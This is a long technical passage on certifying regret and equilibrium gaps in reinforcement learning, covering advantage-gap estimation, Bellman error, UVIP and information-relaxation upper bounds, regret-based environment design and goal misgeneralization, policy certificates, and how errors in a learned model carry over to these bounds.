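Advantages computed in a simulator are noisy estimates, and the largest of several tends to be too high. Suppose a state has ten equally good actions, so that the true gap is 0, and each estimated advantage has an independent normal error with standard deviation 1. The largest of the ten estimates will be about 1.54 on average. With γ = 0.99, the evaluator would divide this by 0.01 and report a regret bound of 154 for a policy that may be optimal.

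The bias grows with the number of estimates, from about 0.56 for two actions to about 2.51 for a hundred. Taking the largest gap over many states increases it further. Averaging 100 runs per action cuts the noise to a tenth, which lowers the bias for ten actions to 0.154, but the regret bound is still 15.4.

How much this bias matters depends on which side of the two-sided bound the evaluator needs. For an upper bound on regret, an estimate that is too high on average is conservative, but any single estimate can still be too low, so a certificate needs a margin. With ten actions, unit noise and n runs per action, all ten estimates lie within 3.46/√n of the truth with probability at least 95%. When γ is 0.99, keeping the resulting error in the regret bound below 1 requires an error in the gap below 0.01. That takes about 120,000 runs per action for a single state, even if the policy's own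 value there is known exactly.

The raw estimate is misleading as a lower bound because it can be positive even when the policy can't be improved. To fix this, the evaluator splits the runs in half, uses one half to pick the most promising action, and uses the other to estimate that action's advantage. The second estimate has no selection bias, so on average it cannot exceed the true gap.

Runs of an endless process also have to stop at some point, which adds a smaller error. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, stopping after 1,000 steps lowers the discounted total by at most 0.0043.

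### Ju and Lan's validation procedures

Ju and Lan propose two ways of estimating the gap from samples. The online procedure reuses the action values that a policy gradient method already estimates during training, so it needs no extra samples. It averages the estimated advantages over all k policies produced so far, then takes the largest average in each state. Averaging first reduces the noise, and therefore the upward bias that comes from taking a maximum. The largest of these averaged gaps across states, divided by 1 − γ, bounds the average regret of the k policies, with an estimation error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. That average includes the poor policies from early in training, so the bound does not apply to the final policy by itself.

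The offline procedure uses N fresh samples to estimate the value and gap of one finished policy, which can come from any algorithm. The estimation error shrinks as 1/√N and grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, but most of it is multiplied by 1/(1 − γ).

They compared the procedures on GridWorld, a small navigation task, over ten training runs. Training used 200, 350 and 500 samples for discount factors of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, and the offline procedure added 50, 125 and 250. They computed the offline gap from the new and training samples together because this gave tighter bounds. The table shows the bound on regret, which is the policy's cost minus the lower bound on the optimal cost.

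| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cost of the final policy | 5.17 | 7.63 | 25.04 |
| Regret bound from exact values | 0.10 | 0.29 | 4.28 |
| Regret bound, offline estimate | 0.33 | 1.03 | 16.02 |
| Regret bound, online estimate | 0.58 | 1.73 | 29.75 |

At γ = 0.9, the offline procedure limits regret to about 6% of the policy's cost, which is useful. At γ = 0.99, the limit is 64%. The policy's cost is much easier to estimate than the bound on the optimal cost. At γ = 0.99, the offline estimate of the policy's cost was off by 1.7, and the bound on the optimal cost was off by 13.5.

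The estimated bounds also use each state's own gap in place of the largest gap over all states, which makes them tighter but not always valid. Ju and Lan show that the possible error shrinks as training goes on, and in their online tests the resulting bound on the optimal cost was always valid. But they averaged over starts in every state. With starts only in s0, using each state's own gap would give STOP, LEFT a regret bound of 0.

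Ju and Lan recommend the offline procedure because it measures the final policy directly. When γ is close to 1 and the bounds are far apart, they suggest using only the estimated cost of the policy. That is sensible for comparing policies, but it gives up the certificate in long-horizon problems, where a small repeated mistake does the most damage.

### Bellman error is a different quantity

In a large problem nobody can run the policy from every state, so a program usually learns an approximate action-value function Q̂ from data. A common check on Q̂ is its Bellman error, the difference between the two sides of the equation that the true action values satisfy:

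Q̂(s, a) − E[r + γQ̂(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy takes there. The Bellman error is zero for every state and action exactly when Q̂ equals Q^π.

Unlike the one-step gap, which measures whether the policy is good, the Bellman error measures whether the values are right for the policy. The true action values of the policy STOP, LEFT have a Bellman error of zero everywhere, but the policy's regret is still 9. Geist and colleagues, however, use "Bellman residual" for a quantity that does equal the gap, which is the value of taking the best action once minus the policy's exact value. If the value function is only approximate, that difference can be negative and is no longer the gap.

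Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) showed in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* that a small Bellman error does not guarantee accurate values. An evaluator therefore cannot rely on a small Bellman error to justify reading the gap from Q̂. Errors that Q̂ makes in the same direction at neighbouring steps mostly cancel in the Bellman error. With γ = 0.99, adding 1 to every true value produces a Bellman error of only 0.01, while adding or subtracting 1 at random produces an error of about 1. Adding 100 to every value also produces an error of 1. For this γ, if the absolute Bellman error averages 1 over the policy's own visits, the average value error can be anything from about 0.5 to 100.

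The upper end of that range comes from a more general form of the performance difference lemma. *On the Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent with Temporal Difference Evaluation* (2025) proves this form, which holds for any guess at the value function. Up to sign, the guess's error in a state is the discounted sum of its Bellman errors along the policy's path, so a hundred small errors in the same direction can add up.

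A larger value error does not always make the gap less accurate. Adding 100 to every action value leaves the advantages unchanged, so the gap is still exact, while random errors of 1 can put the gap off by as much as 2. The Bellman error is about 1 in both cases, so it is no better than value error at ranking value functions by how accurately they give the gap.

Missing data causes a worse problem. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that if the data omit a state-action pair that the policy would reach, infinitely many wrong value functions can have zero Bellman error on the data. In the two-state example, suppose a log contains STOP and GO in s0 but nothing from s1. A program evaluating the policy STOP, LEFT could assign 50 to both GO and LEFT and satisfy the Bellman equation at every logged step. The computed gap in s0 would then be 49, but the true gap is 0.

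Their experiments used five simulated robot tasks with deterministic dynamics, so they could compute the Bellman error exactly. They compared minimising the Bellman error directly with fitted Q-evaluation, which repeatedly fits Q̂ to targets computed from an earlier, frozen copy of itself. Even with a million steps of data from the policy being evaluated, the direct method had the lowest Bellman error and typically the highest value error.

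The direct method's value error was much higher on all five tasks with data from the noisiest version of the policy than with the policy's own data, yet its Bellman error was lower on three of them. On HalfCheetah, a running task, switching from the policy's own data to the noisiest data cut the mean squared Bellman error from 0.96 to 0.09 but raised the value error from 3% to 50% of the average true value. On the noisiest data for Humanoid, the direct method had a Bellman error of 0.07 and a value error of 63%, while fitted Q-evaluation had a Bellman error of 484 and a value error of 10%.

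Fujimoto and colleagues did find a strong correlation between the two errors among value functions trained by the same algorithm, when they measured both on the policy's own data. The Bellman error can therefore help to monitor one training method under those conditions, but not to choose between methods.

### Later work on checking value functions

Since 2022, researchers have mostly looked for better ways to choose among value functions. When transitions are random, they face a difficulty that the robot tasks avoided, because the Bellman error is an average over possible next states but a log usually contains only one of them. van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, explain that squaring the error of each logged step adds a variance term that differs between candidates.

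For example, suppose an action gives no reward and leads with equal probability to one of two states. One state gives a reward of 10 and the other gives −10, and the episode then ends. The true values are 0 for the action, and 10 and −10 for the states. Without discounting, their squared error is 100 at the random step and 0 at the last step, an average of 50. Halving the state values to 5 and −5 gives a squared error of 25 at both steps, so these wrong values have a lower average error than the true ones.

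One remedy is to estimate the average target by regression before squaring, but this means fitting another model for each candidate. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) reduces the work when the candidates come from models of the environment. It uses each model to compute a possible target and keeps the target that best fits the data. The correct target is among these options if one of the models is the true environment.

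van der Laan and colleagues avoid the extra regression with a tournament. The ideal way to weight the logged errors of a candidate would be by its true value error, which is unknown. If another candidate happens to be close to the truth, though, the difference between the two candidates is close to that value error. Their method therefore weights each candidate's logged errors by its difference from every other candidate, subtracts a penalty that grows with the size of the difference, and chooses the candidate whose worst score is lowest. On two sets of test problems it was competitive with an earlier tournament method and often more accurate on one of them, the Hopper robot task. The guarantee is relative to the best candidate available, so if all the candidates are poor, the winner may be poor too. It also requires either a technical condition on the environment or an estimate of how often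 the policy visits each state and action compared with the data.

*Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (van der Laan, 2025) places a weaker requirement on the value function, that predictions match the one-step targets on average among states with similar predicted values. Adjusting the predictions to meet this requirement removes some systematic errors, but it can't separate states that the original predictor treated as alike or make up for poor coverage. *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (2026) instead groups states by an estimate of their prediction error. In four test settings, this estimate correlated more strongly with the true error than the predicted value did. The paper notes that the true error is not available in practice. Obtaining it in the toy problem took 1,500 simulated runs for each state on a 10 × 10 grid.

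Even perfect values only measure how well the policy performs, and most research on minimising the Bellman error also focuses on policy evaluation, according to *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control* (2026). To find the gap, someone with a simulator can check a learned value function more directly by running each of the actions with the largest estimated advantages, following the policy afterwards, and comparing the average results with the policy's own. They should also try a random sample of the other actions, because otherwise they would never test an action that the value function underrates.

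## Bracketing regret from below and above

Nobody needs the optimal policy to put limits on regret. Let L(s) be the value of any policy that someone has found, and let U(s) be any number that is provably at least V*(s). Then

L(s) − V^π(s) ≤ regret of π at s ≤ U(s) − V^π(s)

In the two-state example, the policy STOP, LEFT earns 1. A tester who finds GO, RIGHT, which earns 10, can set L = 10, so the regret of STOP, LEFT is at least 10 − 1 = 9. A tester who knows only that no reward exceeds 10 and that episodes last at most two steps can set U = 20, so the regret is at most 20 − 1 = 19. Further search can raise L and a better argument can lower U, and if L equals U, the tester knows the regret exactly.

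### Lower bounds from the best return seen

The safest lower bound comes from running a rival policy and the judged policy many times each in the true environment and comparing their average returns. Using the best return from any single episode so far in place of the rival's average takes less computation. If nothing in the environment is random, this is a valid choice of L, because repeating the same actions would give the same return. If outcomes are random, it can be far too high. For example, an action that gives a reward of 10 or −10 with equal probability has an expected value of 0, but it will soon produce a best return of 10.

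The best return observed can also be lower than the optimal return. After 100 episodes of STOP, the best return is 1, so the estimated regret is 0. Random actions would find GO, RIGHT in one episode out of four, but if the reward required twenty such choices in a row, they would find it only about once in a million episodes.

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, derive a tighter lower bound for deterministic environments. It uses any recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards:

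regret at s₀ ≥ max over t of [r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(t−1) r_{t−1} + γ^t V^π(s_t)] − V^π(s₀)

Each term in the maximum is the value of a plan that repeats the first t recorded actions and then follows π. Suppose the policy is STOP, RIGHT and the log contains one episode of GO, LEFT, which earned nothing. The best return seen is still 1, but the plan "GO, then follow the policy" is worth 0 + 10, so regret is at least 9.

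The formula requires the policy's true values. If a learned value function wrongly assigns 50 to s1, the formula gives a lower bound of 49 for STOP, RIGHT, although the true regret is 9. Mead and colleagues reduce this risk by looking only a few steps ahead and averaging over different lookahead lengths. The result is a useful estimate of regret but no longer a bound on it.

### Choosing training environments by estimated regret

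Regret estimates matter most in unsupervised environment design, a family of training methods in which an adversary chooses the environments that an agent trains on. Each environment, such as one maze layout, is called a level. The adversary looks for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent learns to reduce it. If both succeed completely, the agent has a minimax regret policy, whose largest regret on any level is as small as possible. An adversary that looked for low returns instead would favour unsolvable levels, where regret is zero because no policy can do better.

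The adversary needs a substitute for the best possible return on each level. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* introduced or adapted two that take little compute, and other methods use more training.

| Estimator | How it estimates regret | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) | Best return seen on the level minus the learned value, averaged over the episode | Too low if no episode went well |
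| Positive value loss (PVL) | Average amount by which results beat the learned value, counting only positive differences | High where the agent does better than expected |
| PAIRED | Return of a second agent, trained to outperform the first, minus the first agent's return | The second agent may also fail to learn |
| FARR | Return of a new policy trained on that level, minus the agent's return | A full training run for every level |

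*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) describes PVL as highly biased because its targets depend on the agent's current policy. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, on a fixed budget, FARR can assess more levels only by making each estimate less accurate.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested MaxMC and PVL, the two estimators that need little compute, in a simulated robot navigation task. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly over ten bands of success rate from 0 to 1, and ran a trained agent on them again. MaxMC correlated slightly with success rate but not with "learnability", defined as p(1 − p) for success rate p, which is highest on levels the agent solves half the time. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but it was so noisy that it also gave high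 scores to levels the agent had already mastered.

On a solvable level, regret falls as the success rate rises, so an estimator that rises with the success rate ranks levels in the wrong order. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the learned values cause this, since the robot sees only part of its surroundings, which makes its future return hard to estimate. They also found that training on regret worked well in settings simple enough for regret to be computed.

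### A test with exact regret: goal misgeneralization

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) compared exact regret with an estimate based on the best return seen. They studied goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a different goal from the intended one. In one maze, a mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese. The cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner during training, so a mouse that runs to the corner does almost as well as one that looks for cheese. Only "distinguishing" levels, where the two goals call for different behaviour, can reveal which goal a mouse is pursuing.

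Their first theorem shows why average reward may not be enough. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, distinguishing levels make up 1% of training, and training gets within 0.01 of the best average return. A policy that always runs to the corner can meet that standard, because it loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and so at most 0.01 on average. It may still fail on most levels after deployment.

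The second theorem concerns minimax regret. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy is optimal on every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε on every level, and therefore on any mixture of levels it meets later. The guarantee covers only levels the adversary could have chosen, and it assumes the reward is correct on rare levels.

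The experiments used three kinds of 13 × 13 maze and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. The baseline, domain randomization, trained on levels drawn at random. Two regret-based methods trained on a buffer of high-regret levels. One, robust prioritized level replay, could only reuse levels it had drawn. The other, ACCEL, also made small edits to them, but in the main experiments no edit could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

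Both regret-based methods were run with each of two regret estimators. The first subtracted the current policy's average return from the best return ever seen on the level. The second used the level's true maximum return instead of the best seen. A shortest-path algorithm gives that maximum for the cheese mazes. In the third maze, Keys and Chests, the mouse uses keys to open chests, and finding the maximum required comparing 21,600 possible orders of collection for each level.

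To learn the right goal, domain randomization needed about 10% of levels to be distinguishing in the corner maze and in Keys and Chests, and about 1% in a maze where the cheese usually sat on a dish. In the corner maze, every regret-based method learned the right goal at 1%. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three mazes at every positive share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 1 in 100,000.

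ACCEL did worse than domain randomization in Keys and Chests when it used the best return seen to estimate regret. Ordinary levels there have 3 keys and 10 chests, and distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. An agent rarely earns a high return on a distinguishing level by chance, because there are so few chests to open. The best return seen was therefore far below the maximum on the levels that mattered, and the adversary failed to favour them. These mazes have no random transitions, so the best return seen was a valid lower bound on the true maximum for every level. But the bound was looser on some levels than on others, which distorted the ranking of levels by regret.

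### When the highest regret cannot be reduced

Exact regret can also misdirect training if the agent can't tell levels apart. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two T-shaped mazes that look identical but have the goal on opposite sides. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for choosing the wrong side. The agent can do no better than guess, which gives an average reward of 0, while the optimal policy for each maze gets 1. The agent's regret therefore stays at 1 however long it trains. Ordinary mazes give a reward of at most 0.9, so their regret never exceeds 0.9. An adversary that maximises regret will keep choosing the T-mazes, and the agent may never learn to solve the others.

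Beukman and colleagues confirmed this with exact regret in several tasks. In one, the agent must pull the correct lever out of 64, and the adversary decides whether the agent can see which is correct. A correct pull earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, and hiding the answer multiplies both rewards by 10. Guessing a hidden answer has a regret of about 19.7, whereas regret with a visible answer is at most 2. Standard regret-based training therefore used hidden answers almost exclusively. The resulting agent solved about 1 in 64 of those, which is the best possible rate, but it failed when it could see the answer.

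The proposed remedy, ReMiDi, first trains on the highest-regret levels. It then fixes the agent's behaviour in every situation those levels can produce, removes levels that look the same, and repeats the process on the rest. ReMiDi solved every level with a visible answer and did as well as the standard method on the hidden ones. On a simulated walking task with a four-legged robot, ReMiDi scored 257 and the standard method scored −50.

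The authors designed these tasks to have irreducible regret, which they note has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason they give is that existing estimators are too inaccurate to find the highest-regret levels reliably, so better estimators could make stagnation more common. The method also requires knowing which observations each set of levels can produce, and this is often impractical.

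The T-mazes show that a policy can have high regret even when it can't be improved. Abdel Sadek and colleagues split average regret under partial observation into the shortfall from the best policy that has the same information as the agent, and the irreducible regret, which comes from comparing the agent with policies that know more. For an agent that guesses in the T-mazes, the shortfall is 0 and the irreducible regret is 1.

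### Upper bounds from the Bellman inequality

However long a search runs, failing to find a better policy does not prove that none exists. An upper bound on regret needs an argument that covers every policy, including those nobody has tried. The standard one starts with a function U that satisfies the Bellman inequality for every state s and every action a:

U(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ E[U(s′)]

Take any policy π′ and apply the inequality to its action in s₀, then again in the state it reaches, and so on. After m steps,

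U(s₀) ≥ E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(m−1) r_{m−1}] + γ^m E[U(s_m)]

As in the performance difference lemma, the last term goes to zero as m grows if γ is below 1 and U is bounded, or if episodes have a limited length and U is zero after the episode ends. The remaining rewards add up to V^π′(s₀), so U(s₀) is at least that large. Since π′ could be any policy, including an optimal one, U(s₀) ≥ V*(s₀).

In the two-state example, with γ = 1, the inequality requires U(s1) ≥ max(0, 10) = 10 and U(s0) ≥ max(1, U(s1)). Setting U(s1) = 12 and U(s0) = 15 satisfies both conditions, so the regret of STOP, LEFT is at most 15 − 1 = 14. The smallest valid choice is 10 in both states, which gives the exact regret, 10 − 1 = 9. The policy's own values, 1 in s0 and 0 in s1, are not a valid choice because they satisfy the inequality in s0 but not in s1.

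The advantage gap bound is a special case, because V^π plus a constant, the largest gap divided by 1 − γ, satisfies the inequality.

Value iteration can tighten a valid U by repeatedly replacing its value in each state with the largest right-hand side over all actions. Belomestny, Levin and colleagues (2021) note in *UVIP* that if U starts above V*, it never falls below it. A safe starting point is the largest possible reward divided by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, about 460 rounds cut the error to a hundredth of its initial size. But each round must update every state using known transition probabilities, which is impossible in most large problems. Fitting U with a neural network avoids a full table of values, but then a violation in an unchecked state can invalidate the bound.

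### Letting the planner see the future

Information relaxation replaces the hard problem of planning under uncertainty with many easier problems. *Information relaxations and duality in stochastic dynamic programs* (Brown, Smith and Sun, 2010) sets out the general method, which grew out of work on pricing financial options. A simulator draws all the random events of an episode in advance, and a planner who can see them chooses the best actions for that scenario. Averaging the results over many scenarios gives an upper bound on V*, since a planner with extra information can always ignore it.

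The two-state example has no randomness to reveal, so the planner finds GO, RIGHT and the bound is exact. Suppose we change what happens after s1 so that LEFT and RIGHT give no reward, and a fair coin decides which one leads to a prize room and which to an empty room. In the prize room, the agent can TAKE the prize, for a reward of 10, or LEAVE it. The best policy is GO, then either side, then TAKE if there is a prize, which has an expected return of 5. A planner that has access to the coin's outcome gets 10 every time. For a policy that stops in s0, the upper bound on regret is therefore 10 − 1 = 9, but the true regret is 5 − 1 = 4.

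A penalty for using the coin can close this gap. Let W be some estimate of how valuable each state is. After every move, the planner pays

W(state reached) − (average of W over the states that the action could have reached)

For an agent that can't see the coin, the positive and negative penalties cancel out on average, so the penalised total still averages at least V*. If W is 10 for the prize room and 0 for the empty one, the penalty for reaching the prize room is 10 − 5 = 5, which subtracts 5 from the prize and leaves 5. The penalty for reaching the empty room is 0 − 5 = −5, which adds 5 to the total and also leaves 5. Seeing the coin no longer helps, and the bound is exactly 5 in every scenario. *Information Relaxation and A Duality-Driven Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Programs* (2020) gives a penalty of this form that also covers random rewards.

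Brown and Smith (2022), in *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs*, explain that bounds without a penalty are often weak and that an ideal penalty requires the optimal value function. In practice, people use an approximate value function, which affects only how tight the bound is, as long as the averages in the penalty are correct.

Some errors in W do not loosen the bound. In the coin example, adding 2 to the optimal value of every state gives a function that satisfies the Bellman inequality and directly bounds V*(s0) by 7. Used as W, the same function gives the exact bound of 5, because the extra 2 cancels in each penalty. *Weakly Coupled Dynamic Program* (2014) proves more generally that, in discounted problems, using a function that satisfies the Bellman inequality to build the penalty gives a bound at least as tight as the function itself.

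### UVIP: building the penalty from the policy

Belomestny and colleagues combine the two ideas in a procedure that takes any policy as input. The procedure needs a simulator that can draw next states for any state and action.

1. Estimate the policy's value V^π in every state.
2. For each state and action, average V^π over simulated next states. The "luck" of a particular next state is its own V^π minus this average.
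3. Start with a function U that is certainly above V*.
4. In each state, draw a next state for every action and compute r + γ(U(next state) − luck). Take the largest result over the actions, repeat with new draws, and replace U with the average of these maxima.
5. Repeat step 4 until U stops changing, then subtract V^π to get an upper bound on regret.

The maximum is inside the average, so the procedure chooses an action after seeing where each would lead. This can't give a lower value than choosing beforehand, so the final U satisfies the Bellman inequality. Subtracting the luck removes most of the benefit of seeing ahead if V^π is close to V*.

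In the coin example, a policy that chooses STOP in s0 and TAKE in the prize room gives U(s0) = 5 and a regret bound of 4, which equals the true regret. If the policy instead chooses LEAVE in the prize room, V^π is 0 in both rooms, so there is no luck to subtract and the regret bound rises to 9. The two policies behave identically from s0 and have the same regret, but the second provides a worse penalty.

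Belomestny and colleagues prove that the largest bound over all states is at most 1 + 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest regret. An optimal policy therefore has a bound of zero. For other policies, the largest bound can be up to 19 times the largest regret when γ = 0.9, and up to 199 times when γ = 0.99.

In small test problems, the bound shrank towards zero as the policy approached the optimum. In a task with several rooms, the researchers made a policy act at random half the time in one room, and the bound rose mainly there, so the bound can help locate weak parts of a policy. On TwinRooms, another navigation task, UVIP took 49 to 82 seconds on average, compared with 74 to 121 for fitted Q-evaluation, though both times varied widely between runs.

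They also conclude from wide bounds on Acrobot, a task in which a two-link arm must swing upwards, that two trained policies are "good but far from optimal". An upper bound can't show that the policies are far from optimal, because the bound may be loose. Only a better policy could settle the question.

When U is estimated from samples, it is too high on average, but a single run can still fall below V*. The safety margin derived in the paper depends on the policy's regret, which is unknown. In tasks with continuous states, the procedure computes U at a finite set of points and interpolates between them. In the experiments, these points came from the policy's own episodes. For STOP, LEFT, that would leave out s1, the state that matters most.

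### An upper bound in the wrong model

All these upper bounds take rewards and next states from a known environment or a simulator. If that source is wrong, the bounds are not guaranteed to hold in the true environment. In the estimated model M-hat, where RIGHT pays −1 instead of 10, the function U(s0) = 1, U(s1) = 0 satisfies the Bellman inequality in every state. This proves that the policy STOP, LEFT has no regret in M-hat, but its regret in the true environment M is 9. Information relaxation and UVIP give the same answer if they draw their samples from M-hat. Belomestny and colleagues similarly note that value iteration no longer guarantees an upper bound when estimated transition probabilities replace the true ones.

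Lower bounds are easier to check. If a rival policy looks better in M-hat, a tester can run it in M and measure the difference. The same test can disprove an upper bound. For example, one run of GO, RIGHT earns 10, which disproves the claim that V* is at most 1. But running other policies can never confirm an upper bound, because an untried policy might exceed it.

### Policy certificates

A program that learns in the true environment can account for uncertainty by adding a margin wherever it has little data. In *Policy Certificates*, Dann, Li and colleagues (2019) use such margins to compute two guarantees before each episode. A return certificate is an interval that contains the expected reward of the policy about to run, and an optimality certificate is an upper bound on that policy's regret. The probability that all certificates are correct across all episodes can be chosen in advance,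 for example 95%. Dann, Li and colleagues suggest that when the certified performance is too low, a human expert could take over a patient's treatment, and an automated customer service could charge less.

Their algorithm for small problems, ORLC, repeats the following steps:

1. From all the data so far, compute the average reward and the frequency of each next state for every state and action.
2. Give each state and action a margin that shrinks as the number of visits grows.
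3. Working backwards from the last step, compute an optimistic value for each action by adding the margin, and a pessimistic value by subtracting it. Keep both within the range that the remaining steps could possibly pay.
4. In each state, choose the action with the highest optimistic value.
5. Report the pessimistic and optimistic values of the starting state as the return certificate, and the difference between them as the optimality certificate. Then run the episode and add the results to the data.

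The difference limits regret because V* is at most the optimistic value and the policy's own value is at least the pessimistic one. Suppose a program has taken only STOP, and each reward is known to be between 0 and 10. GO could give a reward of 10 and lead to another 10, so its optimistic value is 20. Regret could therefore be as high as 19, whereas planning in M-hat gave an estimate of 0. ORLC would choose GO next and soon observe the rewards available from s1.

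For S states, A actions and H steps, the number of episodes with a certificate above ε grows roughly as SAH²/ε² when ε is small. This is the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors, but the constants are large. One part of the margin is 45SH² times a quantity roughly inversely proportional to the number of visits. With rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, bringing this part below 0.1 at 95% confidence takes more than 23,000 visits to each state-action pair, even in the two-state example, where a single visit reveals everything. The paper also gives a version with tighter margins and the same guarantees.

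Dann and colleagues tested a second algorithm, for problems where rewards depend on background information such as a patient's history. The simulation had 10 states, 40 actions and 5 steps per episode, and ran for 4 million episodes. Halfway through, the researchers changed the distribution of the background information. Regret and the certificates both jumped, and the correlation between them was 0.94. The certificates are therefore good at signaling sudden drops in performance, although a high correlation does not show that they are close to the true regret.

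ORLC issues certificates only for the policies it chooses, but its optimistic value for the starting state is an upper bound on V*. A tester can therefore bound any other policy's regret by subtracting that policy's measured value from this upper bound, after allowing for measurement error.

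## How errors in the model change both measures

A planner can often compute a policy's regret and equilibrium gap exactly in an estimated model M-hat. Whether those figures hold in the true environment M depends on how accurately M-hat predicts the values of certain policies. These policies differ for the two measures, which is the main reason a gap carries over from M-hat to M more easily than regret does.

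### The model-error identity

Write V̂^π(s) for the value of a policy π from state s in M-hat, and Ĵ(π) for its expected total reward per episode there. The model error for action a in state s is

δ^π(s, a) = r(s, a) − r̂(s, a) + (average V̂^π of the next state in M) − (average V̂^π of the next state in M-hat)

The first two terms are the error in the reward. The last two are the effect of wrong transition probabilities, which is zero if M-hat misplaces probability only between states with the same modelled value.

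For problems with a fixed number of steps, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, prove that

J(π) − Ĵ(π) = E[ Σ_t δ^π(s_t, a_t) ]

where the states and actions come from running π in M. With discounting, the error at time t has weight γ^t.

The identity follows from the general form of the performance difference lemma, using M-hat's values as the guess at the value function. Jiang and Xie (2025) show in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that the Bellman error of those values in M equals the model's error.

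In the two-state example, M-hat's only error is that it gives RIGHT a reward of −1 instead of 10, so the model error there is 10 − (−1) = 11. The policy GO, RIGHT takes RIGHT once, so its true value is its value in M-hat plus this error, or −1 + 11 = 10. The policy STOP, LEFT never takes RIGHT, so its value is 1 in both M and M-hat.

### Twice the value error

Suppose π̂ is the best policy in M-hat and π* is the best in M. Then

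J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The middle bracket can't be positive, because no policy has a higher value than π̂ in M-hat. If M-hat's values for π* and π̂ are each within e of the truth, the other two brackets are at most e each, so the true regret of π̂ is at most 2e. If the planner instead returns a policy whose value in M-hat is d below the best, the bound becomes 2e + d.

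The argument for the equilibrium gap is the same. For every change φ in the deviation class Φ,

J(φ(π)) − J(π) ≤ Ĵ(φ(π)) − Ĵ(π) + 2e

so a gap of zero in M-hat means a true gap of at most 2e. Here e has to bound the value error for π and for every policy φ(π) that the class allows.

The factor of 2 is unavoidable. If two actions are truly worth 4 and 6, a model that is wrong by 1 on each can assign both a value of 5. A planner might then choose the worse action, with a regret of 2.

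For STOP, LEFT in the two-state example, the three bracketed terms are 11, −2 and 0, which add up to the true regret of 9. The 11 arises entirely because M-hat underestimates the value of GO, RIGHT. Running the chosen policy would reveal any overestimate of its own value, but not an underestimate of another policy's value.

The gap bound avoids this difficulty when few changes are permitted. Testing the policy (STOP, LEFT) for a single changed action in s0 requires accurate values from M-hat only for STOP and for GO followed by LEFT. Both values are accurate, so the gap of zero computed in s0 is correct. In s1 the permitted changes include RIGHT, and the error of 11 hides a true gap of 10. In either state, the tester can list every policy whose value matters before starting, and can try each one if that is possible in M. But the regret bound also requires an accurate value for the unknown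 optimal policy π*.

Ju and Lan's bound on regret requires a small gap in every state, or at least in every state that an optimal policy visits, so M-hat still has to predict action values accurately in all of those states.

### Ten steps and a 1% error

Errors in transition probabilities build up over an episode. A common measure of them is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose this distance is at most 0.01 for every state and action, episodes last 10 steps, and rewards are known and lie between 0 and 1.

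After the first action, nine steps remain, so the modelled values of two possible next states differ by at most 9. The first transition therefore contributes an error of at most 0.01 × 9. The second contributes at most 0.01 × 8, and so on, which gives

0.01 × (9 + 8 + … + 1) = 0.45

The modelled value of each first action may thus be off by up to 0.45, so one action is certain to be better than another only if its modelled value is more than 0.9 higher. The largest possible total in this problem is 10.

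The general formula that Zhu and colleagues give for this case is ½H(H − 1)ε, where H is the number of remaining steps and ε is the transition error. With two steps left, the required margin is only 0.02. With 100 steps left, it is 99 out of a possible 100, so almost nothing can be certified from the model. Bringing that margin back to 0.9 would require a transition error of about 0.00009. Reward errors of up to 0.01 per step can add another 0.1 to the value error over ten steps.

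Because the 0.01 applies to every state and action, the value error is at most 0.45 for every policy, including the unknown best one. A policy with no regret in M-hat therefore has a true regret of at most 0.9. Bounding the regret through one-step gaps gives a weaker result. A policy with zero gaps in M-hat can have a true gap of up to 0.9 at the first step, 0.72 at the second and so on, which add up to a regret bound of 3.3.

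Results that bound value error in terms of model error are called simulation lemmas. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) improves the usual bound to one that is tight, including constants, and grows less than proportionally with the transition error. The usual bound is too high because it counts a new error at every step, even after the true and modelled episodes have diverged. Counting only the first divergence lowers the bound on value error from 0.45 to about 0.44, which hardly matters. In an infinite-horizon problem with γ = 0.99, it lowers the bound from 99 to about 50, which is still half of the largest possible value.

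### Small errors that reverse a ranking

These bounds describe the worst case. Zhu and colleagues use two constructions to show that the size of a model's prediction error is a poor guide to the harm the error does.

In the first case, action A leads to a prize with probability 0.5 in both M and M-hat. Action B leads to it with probability 0.495 in M and 0.505 in M-hat. If the prize is worth 10, B's expected reward is 0.05 higher than A's in M-hat but 0.05 lower in M. The transition error is 0.01, and the same reversal can happen with any smaller error. A program that gradually improves its policy in M-hat will keep raising the probability of B, and its expected reward in M will keep falling.

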